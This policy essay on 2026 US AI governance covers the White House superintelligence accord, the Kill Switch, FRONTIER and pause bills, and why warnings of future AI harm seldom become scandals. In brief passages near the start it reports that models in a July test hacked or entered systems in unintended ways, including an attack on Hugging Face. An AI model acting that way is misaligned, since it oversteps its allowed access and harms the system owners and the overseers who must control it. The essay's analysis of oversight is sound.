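President Trump rejected new legal controls and chose what he called "self-policing". On September 29, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

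The accord addresses what happened in July, since its monitoring is supposed to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. But according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023, and the tests still went wrong three years later.

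On December 3, officials and the companies set the first dates. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by December 31, and minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the promises have changed anything.

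### Bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies with the most expensive and profitable models to keep the ability to shut them down, and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

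The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the attack started in a test. Two days is also little time to draft such a bill, so Lieu and Moran may have written much of it with other dangers in mind.

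Critics also disagree with the remedy. Bill Gates argues that policymakers should require continuous monitoring instead of a shutdown switch. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies to have a switch that no government controls. In September the Senate blocked his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build one.

The broader FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from a draft they had released in June. After the Hugging Face attack and the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting it to expand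 incident reporting and require companies to disclose when AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not accepted her changes by December 1. The disclosures may make an existing bill tougher, as Snowden's disclosures did to the EU's data protection law.

Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill that would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Companies would also have to test their models, publish the results and admit independent evaluators. Anthropic says it has promoted these ideas since June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. An accused company may be sincere when it drafts the law meant to control it, but Amazon's lobbyist also wrote the first draft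 of Virginia's privacy law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill, introduced in September, would require companies to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. The Senate and House versions were both still in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

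The pending bills, like the whistleblower bill, will die in January unless they pass first. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, although the question combined fears about AI with complaints about local construction and electricity use. Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. To override a veto, the incoming Democratic majorities would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

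## Why warnings about future AI harm are hard to turn into a scandal

Officials investigated AI companies in 2026 mostly because of things that had already happened. The larger warnings, that AI could one day kill millions of people or escape human control, have led to much less official action, although most Americans say they share the worry. One explanation is that a scandal needs a breach, a secret, a victim, an angry public and facts a reporter can check, and that a future danger offers none of these. Some of these obstacles are serious, but the research behind the best-known one, the lack of a victim, is weak.

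### Building a risky model is legal

Hardly any law stops a company from building a model that its own researchers consider dangerous. Rachel Carson faced the same difficulty, because farmers and officials were spraying pesticides legally. Breaking a norm can also cause a scandal, and the public does seem to hold one about AI. In a September 2026 survey, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But nobody has defined "far enough", so nobody can show that a company has fallen short of it.

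When no other standard exists, critics can judge a company by its own promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI that is smarter than people. *Fortune* reported the following May, citing unnamed sources, that the research team had never received anything close to that. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing its safety tests. Google had published a short report some weeks after the release and said it was keeping its commitments. Neither story got much attention from people who didn't already follow AI. Both promises were voluntary, so no court or regulator had to decide whether the companies had broken them.

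Breaking a rule can cause a scandal even when the harm is only statistical, as it did at Volkswagen. In September 2015 American regulators announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers estimated that the extra pollution from the American cars had caused about 60 early deaths, though they could not identify the victims. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, and in 2018 the European Union tightened its system for approving new cars. An AI developer that rigged a safety test might cause similar outrage, but the test Volkswagen cheated on was compulsory and had a legal limit. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is a small step towards rules of that kind. Even modest rules about testing could therefore matter more than they seem to, because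 a later exposé could show that a company had broken them.

### The companies announce the danger themselves

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later, 70 per cent of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

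Some AI executives already warn publicly of catastrophe, so a reporter who discovers that one of them privately fears it has discovered very little. The tobacco memos were damaging because the executives had denied under oath what their own lawyer had written. Public warnings may even protect AI companies, as the warnings on cigarette packs protected tobacco companies in court.

The companies are less frank in their formal documents than in interviews. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of these companies, 32 acknowledged none. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of the people who built or use it. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger of racing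 rivals at the expense of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders talk most about catastrophe, were not in the sample because they were not listed companies.

Saeri and colleagues also compared these documents with the judgments of 272 AI risk experts. The risks that the experts thought most severe were no more likely to appear in them than the others. The correlation was −0.16, too close to zero to mean much.

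The disclosures companies do make are often too vague to be false. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the share of large American companies naming AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Yet companies revised their wording to reflect a specific incident in only about 1 per cent of the cases the researchers studied. Similarly, after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began warning investors about hacking regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became worse at predicting which companies would suffer breaches.

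Reporters can still look for specific facts, such as a bad test result that a company left out of its published report or a safety team's advice that managers overruled. These can show that a company has already deceived people, even if the feared catastrophe never happens.

### Victims who do not exist yet

Psychologists have long held that people respond more strongly to a particular victim than to a statistic. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, argued that this holds even when people know nothing about the victim except that the victim has already been chosen. In one experiment, people gave more towards a house for a poor family when the charity had already selected the family than when it had not yet chosen one. The people a future AI system might harm are also not yet determined, so warnings about them may draw a weaker response.

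The effect is well known but small. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), which pooled 41 studies, put the correlation at 0.05, which accounts for a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in how much people help. The effect appeared reliably mainly under narrow conditions, such as when researchers asked for money and showed a photograph of one poor child. Even that estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed replication of the best-known experiment, with an effect size of .000. Another team gave 1,835 Americans a story about either one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and found no difference in how much they were willing to donate.

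There is better evidence that sympathy does not grow with the number of victims. *Helping one or helping many?* combined 95 samples, with 13,259 people in total, and found that larger groups of victims received less help. The prospect of millions of deaths may therefore not move people more than one death does. But these experiments mostly measured donations, and somebody who won't give five dollars might still support a law. Culpepper and Lee did ask about regulation in their surveys, and found that victims' stories had no special effect.

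Warnings about future harm have no victim yet, which is probably more of a practical problem than a psychological one. Megan Garcia could sue Character.AI over her son's death and lobby California's legislators for a year afterwards, but someone whom an AI system may injure in 2035 can't do either now. American courts generally require a plaintiff to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen, so lawsuits like those that forced tobacco companies and Meta to disclose internal documents would be much harder to bring over a future risk.

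### Odds that a reporter cannot check

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Nobody can confirm that the estimate is right, so a reporter can confirm only that he gave it.

Specialists disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe from AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 5 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and barely changed their minds.

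The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted were more pessimistic about harms short of extinction. They judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The researchers' examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach. People who choose to study AI risk are also more likely than others to think it is large.

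Because experts disagree, an accused company can respond by quoting another expert. The disagreement also makes it almost impossible for officials to confirm the central claim about future harm, and official confirmation came closer than any other feature to being shared by all eight earlier cases. Officials could confirm narrower claims, such as that a model gave testers working instructions for an attack and that its developer knew this before release. Serious doubt about DDT's safety was enough to start the legal process against it, but such doubt is not yet enough under American AI laws.

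### Worry and anger

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections, heard many complaints about AI from voters, but he said at an event that they "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, sounded resigned when he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

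Culpepper and colleagues attribute most of a scandal's effect on opinion to anger. They cite research finding that anger pushes people to act and makes them less likely to look for opposing information. In Norway, anger strongly predicted support for climate policies, even ones that would cost people money. Fear has different effects. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues gave almost a thousand Americans news reports chosen to provoke either fear or anger. The frightened participants expected more danger and planned more precautions, while the angry participants expected less danger and preferred harsher policies. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues found that anger did more than anxiety to get Americans involved in election campaigns.

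This evidence suggests that worried people will want protection but do little to get it, and polls on AI show roughly that. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of Americans want more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025, and only 12 per cent want less. About eight in ten told another pollster that keeping AI under human control should be a very important aim of government. Yet when a Republican polling firm asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1 per cent. The exit poll that found AI and data centres mattered to most voters let them name as many factors as they liked, so the two results are compatible.

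The incidents of 2026 made the danger easier to picture, but public opinion moved slowly. The share of Americans who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Culpepper and colleagues also found that their scandal article changed the views only of readers who already disliked technology companies or could learn something new from it. Most Americans have already heard that AI might be dangerous, so they learn little from another warning. But many distrust the companies, and they would also learn something new from a report of actual deceit.

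### What the oil companies knew

Exxon's climate forecasts, which journalists exposed in 2015, are the closest test of what happens when somebody proves that a company privately foresaw a harm decades ahead. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard compared 187 of the company's documents from 1977 to 2014. They found that 80 per cent of the internal papers and 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed articles acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Of the opinion pieces the company had paid newspapers to print, only 12 per cent acknowledged this and 81 per cent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil accused the researchers of cherry-picking. In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf checked the company's old forecasts against later temperatures and found that between 63 and 83 per cent had been accurate.

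Lawsuits against oil companies over climate change have achieved little so far. New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018, alleging that it had misled investors about the cost of future climate rules, and lost at trial the next year. Dozens of states, cities and counties have sued oil companies since 2017, many of them alleging that the companies deceived the public. The companies spent years disputing whether these cases belonged in state or federal courts. In January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to stop Honolulu's suit, but judges elsewhere have dismissed similar ones. By the end of 2025 no American court had ordered an oil company to pay for climate damage. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024.

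Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 that charge fossil fuel companies for damage from past emissions, and the federal government sued to block both in 2025. The laws apply whether or not a company deceived anyone, so the documents could have helped the laws pass only by making the companies less popular.

Lawyers suing tobacco companies could add up a state's spending on sick smokers, but nobody can trace a particular flood to one company's oil. Responsibility for harm from AI would probably be easier to establish than for climate damage and harder than for smoking, since investigators could sometimes trace an attack or an accident to one model.

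Researchers could not show that Exxon's forecasts were accurate until the warming had happened. Leaking them in 1982 would have added little to a public report from the National Academy of Sciences, which had made a similar estimate in 1979. Unlike Exxon, AI companies admit the general danger, so lawyers have to look for specific false assurances, as California's attorney general has done in his case against OpenAI.

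### Whether the parties have divided

Corporate scandals tend to cross party lines, but the Exxon story did not in the United States, where voters were already divided over climate change. Opinion on AI may be dividing in the same way. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives.

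American voters on the left and right differ more over whether to pause AI than over whether it will destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), a conservative outlet's account of a Politico survey, reports that 17 per cent of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58 per cent on the left wanted to pause its development, compared with 44 per cent on the right. The survey also covered five other countries, and party differences were sharper in the United States than in Europe or Canada, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should keep its lead in AI even if that meant taking risks.

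Two surveys that YouGov conducted within days of each other that September give different impressions of how partisan views of AI are. In one, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on the other, found that views did not closely follow party.

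Support for regulation remains broad, at 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans in Navigator's survey. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 per cent of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. The parties' voters seem to disagree much more about how grave the danger is and how fast to develop AI than about whether companies should follow rules. An exposé about a company that lied would probably still reach voters in both parties, while another prediction of extinction might not.

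### What can go wrong with exposure

People who want attention for a warning have a reason to choose its most alarming version, which opponents can later quote against them. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since. Before the 2024 elections many people warned of a flood of AI-made disinformation. Those warnings did not come true, and Gardner (2026) uses this as an argument against regulation in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*.

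Even an honest warning can look wrong. If Hubinger is right that the chance of catastrophe is a little over 10 per cent, he will still look wrong almost nine times out of ten. By contrast, a whistleblower's report of a failed safety test will still be true if nothing terrible follows.

Exposure may also produce rules about whatever harm is easiest to see. In November 2026 opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against having one nearby. The noise and demands on resources are real, and residents are entitled to object, but a company can build in another county, and the vote has no effect on how it tests its models. None of the five risks that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated most severe was environmental. Some critics fear instead that talk of extinction distracts people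 from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

Companies can also respond to exposure by keeping fewer records. After embarrassing emails hurt Microsoft in its antitrust trial, Google told employees in 2008 to be careful what they wrote, and it set internal chats to delete themselves after a day. In 2023 a federal judge called this the most disturbing suppression of evidence he had seen as a judge. Meta's researchers described similar caution after Frances Haugen's leak. Such caution would be worse in AI, where a developer may be the only organisation able to run a dangerous test, and nobody would learn the result if its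 lawyers discouraged the test.

Compulsory reporting reduces that temptation, and it can change conduct without a leak or a scandal. Injuries in American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Saeri and colleagues note that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent compared with European peers after the law required them to report the figures.
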